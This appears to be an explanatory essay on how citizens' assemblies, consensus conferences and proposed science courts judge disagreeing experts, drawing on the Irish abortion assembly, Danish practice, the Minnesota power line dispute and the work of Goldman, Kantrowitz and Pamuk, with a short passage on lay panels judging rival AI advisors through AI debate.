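# Citizens' assemblies and lay panels as judges of competing experts and AI advisors

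## How lay panels hear experts

A mini-public is a small group of citizens that learns about a public issue, discusses it and reports its conclusions. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, class and region. Most members arrive with no special knowledge of the subject. They learn largely from expert witnesses, who are specialists invited to inform the panel or argue a position, and from campaigners and people with direct experience. Public bodies have run such panels on abortion, drug use, biodiversity loss and genetically modified food. Formats differ considerably in how members hear the experts and in what organisers ask members to do when experts disagree.

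A citizens' assembly is the largest of the common formats and ends in votes on recommendations. A consensus conference, which Danish organisers developed, has a much smaller panel that questions experts in public about a technology and writes an agreed report. A citizens' jury hears witnesses over a few days, somewhat as a trial jury does, except that the jurors question the witnesses themselves.

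| Format | Usual size | Length | How members hear witnesses | How members decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens’ assembly | Often about 100 | Several weekends | Talks by invited speakers, then questions, with discussion at small tables | Votes |
| Consensus conference | 12 to 16 | Two preparatory weekends and a public conference of about four days | Experts answer the panel’s own questions in public | An agreed document, without a majority vote |
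| Citizens’ jury | 12 to 50 | A few days | Witnesses give evidence and jurors question them | Agreement or a vote, depending on the organiser |

On a panel of fourteen, each member can question a witness and follow up. An assembly of ninety-nine is too large for that, so members work in groups at tables, and the facilitator who runs a table's discussion often passes their questions to the witness. Whatever the format, the panel normally advises and somebody else decides. In Ireland, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *About Citizens' Assemblies*, neither government nor parliament has to accept an assembly's recommendations, though both undertake to respond to them in public.

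### The Irish assembly on the Eighth Amendment

Carnegie UK's *Citizens' Assembly of Ireland* describes the Irish process of 2016 to 2018, known mainly for its work on abortion, as one of the most widely cited examples of its kind. In 1983 Irish voters had approved the Eighth Amendment, which added Article 40.3.3 to the constitution. The article, quoted in Carolan's *Considering the First Phase of Ireland's Citizen Assembly* (2017), required the state to defend the right to life of the unborn "with due regard to the equal right to ...". By 2016 a doctor could lawfully end a pregnancy only where it put the woman's life at real and substantial risk, including a risk of suicide. Most of the larger parties wanted some change but disagreed about what it should be, according to *Irish Citizens' Assembly* on Participedia, an online collection of participation projects. In July 2016 the Oireachtas,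 the Irish parliament, referred the question to an assembly of 99 citizens.

Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge, chaired the assembly. She described its procedure to a parliamentary committee in September 2017 (Houses of the Oireachtas, 2017). A polling company, Red C, recruited the members and a list of substitutes to quotas for age, gender, social class and region, based on the 2011 census and later population estimates. Its recruiters went door to door, according to Participedia. An advisory group, a body that helps organisers choose witnesses and check materials, assisted Laffoy with the programme. It included specialists in constitutional law, medical law, ethics and obstetrics. The group suggested speakers, and a steering committee of Laffoy and members elected by the others was responsible for ratifying the names.

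The assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. A summary prepared for members (Citizens' Assembly, 2017) names every speaker at the first four. The opening weekend covered the history of the law, how doctors applied it and the services for women in a crisis pregnancy, and finished with an introduction to ethical reasoning that did not discuss abortion. Members then told the organisers what else they wanted to know, which shaped the later programme. In January, two hospital consultants explained how doctors diagnose foetal abnormalities and care for women who continue the pregnancy. Two lawyers spoke next, and in the afternoon two ethicists took opposite sides on the moral status of the foetus. The February weekend dealt with abortion in other countries, rape and the regulation of doctors, and a second pair of ethicists disagreed about reproductive autonomy.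 Members also discussed a random sample of 300 of the roughly 13,000 public submissions.

The fourth weekend, in March, began with three legal papers. Members then heard recorded testimony from six women affected by the amendment. On the Sunday, they heard from 17 advocacy groups and representative organisations. Each group had ten minutes, and members asked questions at the end of each session.

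Laffoy counted 25 experts, which matches the names in the programme. Only four of them, the two pairs of ethicists, argued for a side. Laffoy chose the others for their expertise and for what she judged to be their ability to give impartial information. She told the committee that members could therefore listen to the content without having to consider whether personal views lay behind it. Anti-abortion activists later called the selection process rigged. None of the doctors or lawyers among the 25 faced an opponent. Doctors for Life Ireland and Doctors for Choice did take opposite sides in a session on the Sunday of the fourth weekend, but their doctors spoke for advocacy groups and had ten minutes each. *Changed Utterly* (2022) makes a related criticism, that the assembly tended to favour monologue over dialogue.

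Laffoy had hoped to finish in four weekends but added a fifth because the law had proved so complicated. The transcript of that weekend, from the Citizens' Assembly (2017), shows how the members got from evidence to votes. For each ballot, Laffoy explained the wording. The members usually discussed it in private at their tables, and then questioned three lawyers and a doctor from the advisory group in open session. They voted in secret, in booths, while a retired returning officer supervised, and each result determined which question came next. The organisers skipped the table discussion for the first ballot because it offered two plainly worded options.

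On the first ballot, 79 of the 91 members present (87%) voted against keeping Article 40.3.3 in full, and 12 voted to keep it. The second ballot offered a choice between deleting the article and replacing or amending it, and here the members depended on a legal prediction. Brian Murray, a senior barrister, had told them that after simple deletion parliament might be free to legislate as it liked, the constitutional position from before 1983 might revive, along with any rights of the unborn it implied, or the pregnant woman's rights to privacy and autonomy might prevail in many situations. Murray thought the first outcome was the most likely. Laffoy stressed to the members that nobody could be certain. They chose to replace or amend the article, with 56% of the vote. *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*, in The Irish Times, gives the count as 50 to 39, with two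 abstentions. The newspaper's reporter heard some members say they had voted that way because of Laffoy's advice.

In the third ballot, a majority of 57% chose as the replacement a provision that expressly authorised parliament to legislate. The draft wording had mentioned termination of pregnancy and any rights of the unborn; the version in *Closing Speech by Chairperson, Ms. Justice Mary Laffoy* (Laffoy, 2017) also mentions any rights of the pregnant woman. On the Sunday, the members voted on 13 possible grounds for a lawful termination, up from eight in the draft. All 13 won majorities, from 99% for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life down to 72% for socio-economic reasons and 64% for termination without restriction as to reasons. Secondary accounts of the earlier votes need some care, as Participedia's entry reports the vote counts of 79, 50 and 51 in the first three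 ballots as percentages.

Laffoy sent the report to parliament in June 2017. A committee of both houses then held its own hearings and published a report in December. The Houses of the Oireachtas' *Committee on the Eighth Amendment of the Constitution publishes report* (2017) gives its main conclusion as the removal of Article 40.3.3. On 25 May 2018, the government held a referendum on replacing the article with a provision allowing parliament to legislate on abortion. Carnegie UK records that 66% of voters approved the change, and parliament legalised and regulated abortion services later that year.

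### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish consensus conference starts from the panel's questions. Denmark's parliament established the Danish Board of Technology in 1986 to inform parliament and the public about new technologies. By Participedia's count, the Board ran more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, on subjects including genetically modified food, electronic identity cards and the future of the private car. The government dissolved the public board in 2011, and a private foundation has continued to use the format.

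Process Arts’ *Consensus Conference+Method* describes a process in which a planning committee first takes responsibility for fairness. The committee selects about 14 citizens, hires a professional facilitator and books two weekends of preparation, when the citizens study the subject and write questions for the experts. The organisers propose experts to suit those questions, and the citizens can ask for additions or removals before the organisers settle the list.

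*The Danish Board of Technology*, Heierbacher's case study from about 2002, describes the four-day public conference that follows, at which the citizens talk at length with the experts, deliberate among themselves and then present their recommendations to the government and the press. The witnesses can include interested parties and policymakers as well as scientists. The panel decides by consensus rather than majority vote, and Perko (2025) distinguishes this consensus from a negotiated bargain. A group of 12 to 16 may be able to write a document that all its members accept. That would be much harder with 99, and the Irish votes of 56% and 57% show how divided an assembly can remain after months of studying together.

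The two procedures also give citizens control at different points. Irish members could ask for topics and comment on the wording of the ballots, but Laffoy and her advisers designed the opening programme and chose the experts. The Danish panel decides what the hearing is about before the experts speak, so an expert who would rather discuss a pesticide's chemistry may have to answer a question about who pays if it contaminates a well.

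Danish politicians have sometimes acted on the result. After a conference whose panel objected to blood tests for job applicants, parliament took up the subject, and such requirements became illegal in 1992. Heierbacher's case study attributes this partly to the conference, but also reports that such influence was rare. It cites a European survey in which 75% of Danish members of parliament knew of consensus conferences, but only 13% of those who knew of them thought that they sometimes led to parliamentary debates or initiatives. Citizen deliberation on technology still became known as a hallmark of Danish democracy, and *Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) tested that reputation empirically.

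### Facts, forecasts and values

Experts can disagree in front of a panel about quite different kinds of things, and a panel's record in judging one kind of disagreement is weak evidence of how well it will judge the others.

A dispute about fact concerns how things are or were, such as how often a scan misses a serious foetal abnormality, or how many Irish women travelled to Britain for an abortion in a given year. The answer doesn't depend on what the panel believes, and can be found with enough evidence. Researchers can therefore measure panel accuracy, meaning how often a panel's answers to factual questions are correct, but only where they know the right answer from a source other than the panel.

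A dispute about a forecast concerns what will happen, usually if the government does one thing instead of another. Murray's three consequences of deleting Article 40.3.3 were forecasts about what Irish courts would decide. Forecasts are harder to check than facts because the answer comes late and often never comes. Ireland replaced the article instead of deleting it, so nobody will find out which of Murray's consequences would have followed. We therefore can't tell whether the members who voted for replacement because of the uncertainty were prudent or worried about a remote possibility.

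A dispute about values concerns what matters and how much, such as whether a foetus has a right to life equal to the woman's. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers, but nobody has an independent way to check whether the 79 members who rejected the article or the 12 who would have kept it were right. One can still ask whether the members understood the alternatives, were free to say what they thought, and resembled the people they spoke for.

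Real policy questions mix facts, forecasts and values. A member choosing between abortion limits of 12 and 22 weeks needed to know when doctors can diagnose particular conditions, which is a matter of fact. It would also have helped to know how many women would miss the earlier limit, which is a forecast. Neither determines how much weight to give the foetus at 12 or 22 weeks, which is a value judgement. This mixture also complicates the usual defence of lay panels. The Open University's teaching material on consensus conferences describes a presumption that panel members may change their opinions during the process but keep their fundamental values, and that they can speak for public values because they have no professional or political agenda. It then acknowledges that opinions and values are hard to tell apart, and gives abortion as an example.

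Given these distinctions, the Irish case seems narrower than its reputation suggests. Most of the experts spoke about medicine or law, but the members voted on moral and legal choices about what the constitution should contain and when abortion should be lawful. They did not vote on any dispute about medical facts, and the programme left little room for such disputes. Except on ethics, the organisers had chosen the invited experts for their neutrality, and doctors with opposing views appeared only among the advocacy groups. The programme lists no second barrister to dispute Murray's forecast, even though it was the largest technical uncertainty of the final weekend.

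The members coped with difficult material. In the transcript, one table asks whether deleting Article 40.3.3 would also remove the rights to travel and to information that later amendments had added to it, and a lawyer on the stage confirms that it would. Another member cites a numbered paragraph of Murray's paper and asks how it bears on a woman's right to choose. These are good questions, and they are evidence that ordinary people can follow a constitutional argument, though deciding which of two careful barristers is mistaken is harder than following one.

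The 66% yes vote in the referendum suggests that the assembly's views were close to the electorate's. David Farrell, a political scientist at University College Dublin whom Participedia quotes, valued the assembly for showing politicians how liberal the public had become. Both points concern how well the assembly represented the public's values, not how well it judged experts. If an assembly had instead chosen between two toxicologists who disagreed about the safe dose of a chemical, a matching majority in a referendum would not reduce the uncertainty about the safe dose.

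### Where Ireland’s assemblies stand

Ireland went on to hold assemblies on gender equality, local government in Dublin, biodiversity loss and drug use, the last of which met in 2023. The 2026 version of the Citizens' Assembly's official site lists six assemblies to date, including the constitutional convention of 2013 and 2014, with none now in operation. Glennon, in *Mamdani's New York is listening to its citizens. Why is Ireland not?*, an opinion article from early 2026, dates the pause from March 2024, when voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and on care. An assembly had recommended changes in both areas, but the government put its own wording to the vote instead of a parliamentary committee's draft. Glennon notes that the government's 2025 programme mentions no further assemblies.

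An assembly on artificial intelligence may end the pause. The parliamentary committee on AI called for a citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology in its first interim report, which RTÉ, the national broadcaster, covered in December 2025. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a statement from Fine Gael, one of the governing parties. In November the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, was still proposing one, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers 'AI dividend tax credit' for businesses* (2026). Such an assembly would presumably hear human experts on how AI is affecting jobs, schools and public services, much as earlier assemblies heard doctors and lawyers.

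### Rival AI advisors

A panel could also hear from AI advisors, which are AI systems that give policy advice to officials or citizens. Two advisors may recommend different things, and the official who has to choose may be unable to check the reasoning of either. Researchers at OpenAI proposed AI debate in 2018 to address this sort of difficulty. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, each tries to expose the errors and omissions in the other's case, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone picks one. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when the opponents are equally capable, so honest argument tends to win. A lay panel could be the judge. Members chosen by lottery would mostly have no stake in the company behind either system, and the public might accept their verdict more readily than one from the developers or from a ministry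 that had already bought one of the products. The Irish experience gives some reason to trust such a panel when the advisors disagree about values. But many of their disagreements would be about facts and forecasts, which even a conscientious and representative panel can get wrong.

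## The case for leaving technical facts to experts

Even a conscientious panel can get facts wrong, so organisers could have specialists settle which factual claims are sound and ask citizens only what they want from a policy and how much each aim matters to them. This view doesn't require a low opinion of ordinary people, because judging technical claims is difficult for anyone outside their own field, including a chemist on a panel about interest rates.

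### Hand's paradox and Hardwig's answer

Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, described the problem with asking jurors to choose between experts in a 1901 article on expert testimony. Lawyers call an expert because jurors lack the knowledge to interpret some of the evidence. If the other side's expert disagrees, the jurors need that same knowledge to decide which expert is right. Hand asked how a jury could judge between statements founded on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own" (quoted in Hans, *Juries Judging Science*, 2025).

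Courts still face the problem. Hans describes the American trials over the weedkiller Roundup, in which experts disagreed about whether it had caused the plaintiffs' cancer. Some juries found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer, Monsanto. Whether Roundup can cause that cancer has a single answer, but the split verdicts don't prove that any jury was mistaken, because the plaintiffs' circumstances may have differed. One of the judges wrote after a trial that there was credible evidence on both sides. Judges are not obviously better placed to assess such evidence than jurors. Saks (2023) points out that a judge who must keep unsound testimony from the jury also needs a way to recognise it, and calls falling back on the witness's credibility "more of an illusion than a solution".

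The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that laypeople should usually defer to experts instead of trying to judge for themselves. Someone who believes a claim on an expert's word has not done the research, may be unable to do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig thinks the belief can still be rational, provided the person has good reason to think that the expert has good reason to hold it. He says he believes relativity physics this way because he cannot follow the mathematics. If such beliefs were irrational, most of what anyone believes in a complex society would be irrational too.

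Hardwig therefore rejects the advice to think for oneself about everything, because he expects it to produce cruder and less tested beliefs. He also does not think laypeople can escape their dependence on experts by checking up on them. Good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and a layperson has to ask another expert to find anything subtler.

If someone accepts a claim only because an expert does, that person's belief adds no evidence against a rival expert. So when a citizens' assembly votes between two toxicologists who disagree about a safe dose, the result is not evidence about the dose if the majority simply trusted the toxicologist they preferred.

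Hardwig's argument for deferring to experts works best where there is one expert, or where the experts agree. It does little to help people who have heard two experts contradict each other. Hardwig concedes that a patient with conflicting medical opinions has an "excruciating" practical problem, and insists only that the patient should not make the diagnosis. A panel that hears opposed witnesses is in much the same position.

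### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks whether novices can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts without becoming experts themselves. He defines a novice as someone who has no opinions on the subject, or is not confident enough in their opinions to use them in choosing. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the two experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their track records, agreement from other experts, and other experts' appraisals of them.

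Panels mostly hear arguments. Many of an expert's statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. Listeners also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, especially when the opposing expert disputes it. Goldman thinks they can still learn something from the course of the debate. If one expert answers every point and the other never offers a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more. But listeners cannot tell whether the answers are good, and an expert who replies quickly and smoothly may have mastered the subject or may have been well coached. Psychologists have tested how much mock jurors rely on such surface cues, features of a witness that can persuade whether or not the argument is sound.

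Appraisals by other experts include degrees, professional accreditation and reputation. Established members of a field award credentials to people who have mastered its methods and accepted the propositions those members consider fundamental. A credential is therefore partly a record of agreement with the profession, and it misleads if the profession is wrong. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific support for the expertise of many highly credentialed mental health professionals. Both witnesses in a public dispute are also likely to have doctorates.

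An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice with no other evidence should trust the expert without the financial interest, but often both experts have one. A whole field may also share a bias. If its members exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding, for example, an outsider who consults more of them will hear the same exaggeration.

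Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to check. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether the repair worked. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things before others can check evidently has some special knowledge. But a juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up the witnesses' past successes, and for many policy questions there are few to find. If a chemical slightly raises the cancer rate over thirty years, laypeople will never see for themselves that the toxicologist who predicted it was right.

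### When agreement between experts counts

A panel might instead count the experts on each side. Whether this is sensible depends on how the experts came to agree, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters.

Suppose a panel has no idea whether a chemical is harmful at a certain dose, so it puts the probability that it is at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. An expert who is right 80% of the time, both when a chemical is harmful and when it isn't, then says that this one is harmful. There is an 80% chance the expert would say this if the chemical is harmful, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The testimony is therefore four times as likely if the chemical is harmful, so the odds rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

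If a second, equally reliable expert studies the question independently and agrees, the odds rise by another factor of four, to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But an expert who merely repeats the first would agree whether the claim was true or false, so the panel should stay at 80%. An expert who copies the first expert half the time and otherwise judges independently would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

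| What the panel has heard | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One expert who is right four times in five | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The same expert and an independent one who agrees | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The same expert and one who copies half of the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| The same expert and one who always copies | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The general condition, which Goldman derives from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is that another expert's agreement adds evidence only if

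P(second agrees | first asserts the claim and it is true) > P(second agrees | first asserts the claim and it is false).

An expert who agrees with a colleague only 40% of the time still adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the colleague is right or wrong. A minority can also have the better evidence. If ten experts all repeat one colleague's answer, the eleven together provide only as much evidence as that colleague alone. Two experts who independently reach the opposite answer would outweigh them. If those two and the colleague are each right 80% of the time, the panel should give the minority's answer a probability of 80%.

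To judge how much weight the number of experts on each side deserves, a panel would need to know who had relied on whose data and whether apparently separate studies shared a doubtful assumption. Specialists often know this, but panel members have to be told, perhaps by one of the witnesses in dispute. Goldman accepts that a novice may presume some independence among scientists, since they criticise one another's work, and so may give weight to near-unanimity. But a panel is more likely to hear a dispute when the field is divided, which is when counting experts is least informative.

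Goldman's analysis gives a good argument for taking factual questions away from laypeople, though he does not propose this and describes his own conclusion as mixed. A panel can check the experts' interests, and occasionally their track records, for itself, but these checks often don't show which expert is more credible. Judging the arguments and how independent the experts are takes knowledge that a scientist from a neighbouring field is much more likely to have than a layperson.

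### Citizens set the aims

If experts settle the facts, citizens need another way to stay in charge. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labour. He thinks typical citizens are competent to deliberate about the aims of government, but would have to become experts in economics, sociology and political science to know the best means of achieving them. *Values Only Voting* (2017), a critical blog post, quotes him as giving citizens the task of defining society's aims and legislators the task of "implementing and devising the means". Few legislators are economists either, so they would have to rely on experts to tell them what each measure would achieve. In a version for mini-publics, an assembly might decide how much to spare poorer households from the cost of cutting emissions, while economists worked out which tax or subsidy would do it.

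Christiano argues that citizens can gain power by leaving technical facts to experts. In *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) defends representative over direct democracy and accepts that dividing intellectual work makes power somewhat unequal. But he argues that without this division, the public would make decisions so ineffectively that even the least powerful would have less control over their society. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) adds that people act successfully all the time on reasons they don't grasp themselves, because they rely on doctors, mechanics and friends.

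The comparison with a mechanic is fair only where citizens can see the result, as a driver can see whether the car starts. Citizens who asked for cheaper housing and got a planning reform may not know ten years later whether it helped, or whether the experts who designed it cared as much about cheap housing as the citizens did.

### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who headed the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, designed an institution to establish the facts for such decisions. In 1967 he proposed separating the scientific part of a public decision from its moral and political parts, separating the judges of the science from the advocates, and publishing the results (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). He distrusted the usual scientific advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and did not answer to the public. In 1975 he added cross-examination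 and a standing group of judges. Journalists soon called the idea a science court, a name he disliked.

In 1976 the Ford administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, that worked out a procedure for the science court. Interested groups would propose cases, and the court would choose an advocate for each side. The advocates would list the factual statements they relied on, and each would accept or challenge the other's. Only the challenged statements would go to a public adversarial hearing, where the two sides would answer and question each other under a neutral referee. The judges would be scientists from neighboring fields, who could follow the evidence but would be less likely than specialists to have made up their minds. They would publish the agreed statements, their findings on the disputed ones, and a list of questions that nobody could yet answer. As Kantrowitz explained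 in *Science Court Experiment* (1977), the court would make no policy recommendations. Its findings were meant to help nonscientists decide.

About 250 people attended a meeting on the science court plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. In *The Science Court* (1993), the sociologist and task force member Allan Mazur recalls that the anthropologist Margaret Mead came as the plan's best-known critic but ended up endorsing a test of it. By January 1977, the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a test. Then Jimmy Carter succeeded Gerald Ford, the new administration had other priorities, and the full-scale test never took place.

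The federal energy department did use a similar procedure in the spring of 1977 to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a news report from November 1978, describes how advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses and a panel of mostly specialists scored it. James Decker, who chaired the organising committee, was generally pleased. He said some critics had not taken the job seriously enough, while others changed their minds about a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. But these were technical choices within a research programme, and the department could impose the procedure on everyone involved.

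### The Minnesota power line

Kantrowitz's method ran into much more difficulty in western Minnesota. In 1973, two electricity cooperatives announced plans for a high-voltage line from a coal-fired plant in North Dakota, with 172 miles of it crossing Minnesota. In an interview that WFMT has put online, Paul Wellstone, a political scientist and later a US senator, told the broadcaster Studs Terkel that a young farmer named Jim Nelson found out by accident in June 1974 that the line would cross his land. The magazine Rain reported that farmers at first persuaded county commissioners to refuse zoning approval, but that a new law then gave the state the final say over the route.

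After Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976, his staff identified three issues: compensation for the farmers, whether the utilities had followed the law in choosing the route, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two. In March 1977, Perpich proposed a science court to deal with health and safety, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

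The utilities agreed to a court limited to health and safety, but the farmers rejected that limit. According to Physics Today, they wanted the court also to consider whether anyone needed the line, what other routes it could take, the compulsory purchase of land and the effect on farming. They also wanted Governor Perpich to be the judge instead of scientists. Perpich refused both changes in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

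Wellstone and the physicist Barry Casper, who had interviewed protesting farmers, concluded that the farmers' main grievance was having to give up land without their consent for a social need they doubted existed, not health. The farmers had talked about health partly because procedures such as environmental impact statements gave them an opening to do so. One of the governor's assistants disagreed, saying that health and safety had been by far the main concern at legislative hearings. Kantrowitz replied to Casper and Wellstone that a wider forum was possible, as long as the science court handled only its factual basis.

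Scientists never heard the health evidence in Minnesota, so we can't tell from that case whether they would have judged it badly. But the case shows how much depends on who decides which questions are technical, because the farmers could have accepted every finding about electric fields and still opposed the power line.

### Values in the choice of means

The dispute also illustrates the main objection to leaving means to experts, that choosing a means involves values too. The line could have followed interstate highways, but federal agencies refused because it would be unsightly. State agencies then ruled out wildlife areas, so the utilities turned to farmers' fields. All of these routes would have delivered electricity. They differed in whether they burdened drivers, wildlife or farmers, and an electrical engineer has no special authority on how to rank those burdens.

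A defender of Christiano's division could ask citizens to state such rankings in advance, as part of their aims, but few people weigh farmland against wildlife until somebody proposes a power line through one of them. It would be more realistic to drop the claim that experts should choose means and keep Kantrowitz's narrower claim that they should establish what each option would do. Citizens or their representatives would then use the findings to choose.

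Critics doubted that even this much was possible. Casper argued that deciding which factual questions matter already depends on political values, as the farmers' complaint suggests. The wording of a question can also favour one side. Mazur (1981) imagines a court considering the claim that apple juice has harmful effects. To reject it, the judges would need evidence that the juice had no effect on any kind of illness or death, which is nearly impossible to get. Choosing whether to presume a product safe or harmful until proven otherwise means judging which mistake would be worse.

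Mazur came to think that critics had exaggerated the difficulty of separating facts from policy. At Syracuse University he asked two scientists who considered the fields around power lines dangerous to list their factual claims, then sent the list to scientists on the other side, who called the claims vague and untestable. The two rewrote them, and their opponents found most of the new version much better. Mazur stopped there because it was already clear that he could isolate the factual issues. Kantrowitz ran a few hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, on subjects including missile defence, and Mazur reports no serious trouble keeping policy out of those either. These were informal university exercises, and Mazur had helped to design the science court, so they are modest evidence. They do suggest that opponents can agree on which factual claims they dispute, even if values influenced the choice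 of topic.

The same trials led Mazur to doubt the need for expert judges. Once the two sides had compared their claims point by point, few disagreements remained, and there was too little data to resolve any of them, so expert judges could only have reported that nobody knew. Mazur said that if he were designing the court again, he would leave the judges out and have a referee help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

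That may go too far. Witnesses with more at stake than those in a university seminar might defend a bad claim indefinitely, and then someone competent has to say that it is bad. But when the evidence cannot settle a question, a government still has to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime, and a physicist's opinion on that counts for no more than a farmer's. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would keep the adversarial hearing but have citizens act as the judges.

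## The case for letting citizens judge disputing experts

Pamuk set out her plan for citizen judges in *Politics and Expertise* (2021), which grew out of her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Experts* (2017). The citizens would recommend a policy instead of ruling on facts. Hedlund (2024), reviewing the book for a Swedish political science journal, points out that this is closer to what the Minnesota farmers had wanted.

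### How Pamuk's science court would work

Citizens start a case by collecting a required number of signatures. The question has to be about policy but depend heavily on science, and Pamuk prefers yes-or-no questions. Her examples include whether to impose a national lockdown against Covid-19 and whether to legalise transplanting animal organs into people.

Alexander Stern's review *Judging the Science* (2022), in Issues in Science and Technology, explains how the court would find its experts. The petitioners argue one side and recruit scientists to support it, probably with help from interest groups and some public money. The court's government-paid staff argue the opposite side and recruit experts to support it. A petition for stricter limits on a pesticide would therefore meet an organised opposing case even if few toxicologists objected to the limits.

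The court draws its jurors at random from the area the decision affects, which may be a town or a whole country. At the hearing, the experts present their cases and cross-examine each other, and the jurors question them too. The jurors then deliberate without the experts because, as Pamuk argues in *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?*, scientists' greater knowledge gives them an advantage when laypeople debate them directly. Finally, the jury chooses one of the proposed policies.

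Under Zeynep Pamuk's proposal, the government wouldn't have to adopt a science court's recommendation. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021), she says she is reluctant to give binding power to a few unelected people when most citizens have had no part in the process. She would instead require policymakers to consider the recommendation, and perhaps to hold a second science court if they decline it. Citizens could also bring an issue back when important new evidence appeared.

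### Why she keeps facts and values together

Pamuk objects to a court that rules only on facts because scientists make value judgements while establishing the facts. Evidence is rarely conclusive, so a scientist must decide how much is enough. That depends partly on which mistake would be worse, as in Mazur's apple juice example. In the 1980s, for instance, AIDS activists challenged researchers' standards for experiments because the patients were the ones who would live with the results.

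Levie (2024), in *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, describes Pamuk's example of two kinds of epidemiology. Public health epidemiologists accept many kinds of data and will risk a false alarm to act before a disease becomes dangerous. Clinical epidemiologists want randomised experiments and worry more about intervening by mistake. The two groups could disagree about whether the same evidence was strong enough to justify a lockdown, without either having made an error.

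Scientists also choose what to study. Early in the pandemic, a model from Imperial College London predicted 500,000 deaths in the United Kingdom if the government did nothing and people carried on as normal. In her 2022 article *Politics and expertise*, Pamuk notes that early models like this concentrated on total deaths and left out delayed treatment for other diseases, domestic violence and the economic effects of policies. If scientist judges had checked the Imperial model and found no mistakes, ministers would have had a certified estimate of deaths but no comparable estimate of the harms of a lockdown.

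Hedlund describes a similar mismatch in Brazil, where biotechnology companies could cite studies showing that genetically modified crops were safe. Many of these studies examined safety at the molecular level. The companies' opponents were more worried about local biodiversity and whether small farmers could keep supporting themselves. The studies did not address either concern.

A supporter of Kantrowitz could accept all of this and ask scientists to report how likely each outcome is. Citizens would then decide what probability justifies a lockdown. That would deal with many disputes over standards of evidence, but not with effects that nobody has estimated. Citizens could learn about those omissions at a public hearing and still leave the estimates to scientists. So Pamuk has a strong case for letting citizens question scientific findings, and a weaker one for asking them to choose between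 rival findings.

Pamuk agrees that deciding scientific truth democratically would be "irrational and dangerous". Her jurors decide only whether the evidence is good enough to act on for now, while scientists keep arguing. But this makes the verdict hard to interpret. Jurors who reject a lockdown may think it would save few lives, or that it would save many but still not be worth the harm to children. A single vote doesn't show which, so researchers could not use it to measure the panel's accuracy, and a minister could not tell whether the jurors had misread the evidence.

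### Why the experts question each other

Jurors are unlikely to find the hidden assumptions in a model on their own. Pamuk thinks only another expert can notice when a witness is withholding information or selecting favourable studies, and an expert for the other side has a reason to point it out. Following that criticism is easier for jurors than thinking of it themselves, though they still have to judge how serious it is.

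Her example of what happens without open disagreement is the American swine flu programme of 1976. After a small outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, in which one soldier died, the director of the Center for Disease Control wanted to vaccinate the whole population within three months. He polled his advisory committee by telephone to make sure the members would not oppose him, and President Ford quickly accepted the plan. About 40 million people were vaccinated that year, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to be associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A later report concluded that the scientists had been overconfident and that the committee had given up dissent for the sake of consensus.

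Cross-examination might well have brought out the committee members' doubts. But a court that has to wait for petitioners to collect signatures and recruit experts could easily miss a three-month deadline, and several of Pamuk's examples are emergencies.

### Anderson's indirect tests

Goldman doubted that novices could judge experts' arguments directly, even after hearing both sides. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks they seldom have to. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that laypeople can decide what to believe by judging which experts to trust, and that a high school education and web access are enough to do this reliably. She was writing about voters, but jurors could assess experts in the same way.

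She considers a witness trustworthy if they are in a position to know, report honestly, and respond to evidence and criticism from other researchers. She calls this responsiveness epistemic responsibility. The layperson then asks whether the trustworthy experts agree.

| What to judge | What to look for | Technical knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Degrees, recent research in the field, citations, major grants and prizes | None |
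| Honesty | Money from interested parties, past fraud, misleading use of data or quotations, misrepresentation of opponents | None for funding or proven fraud; often some for misleading data |
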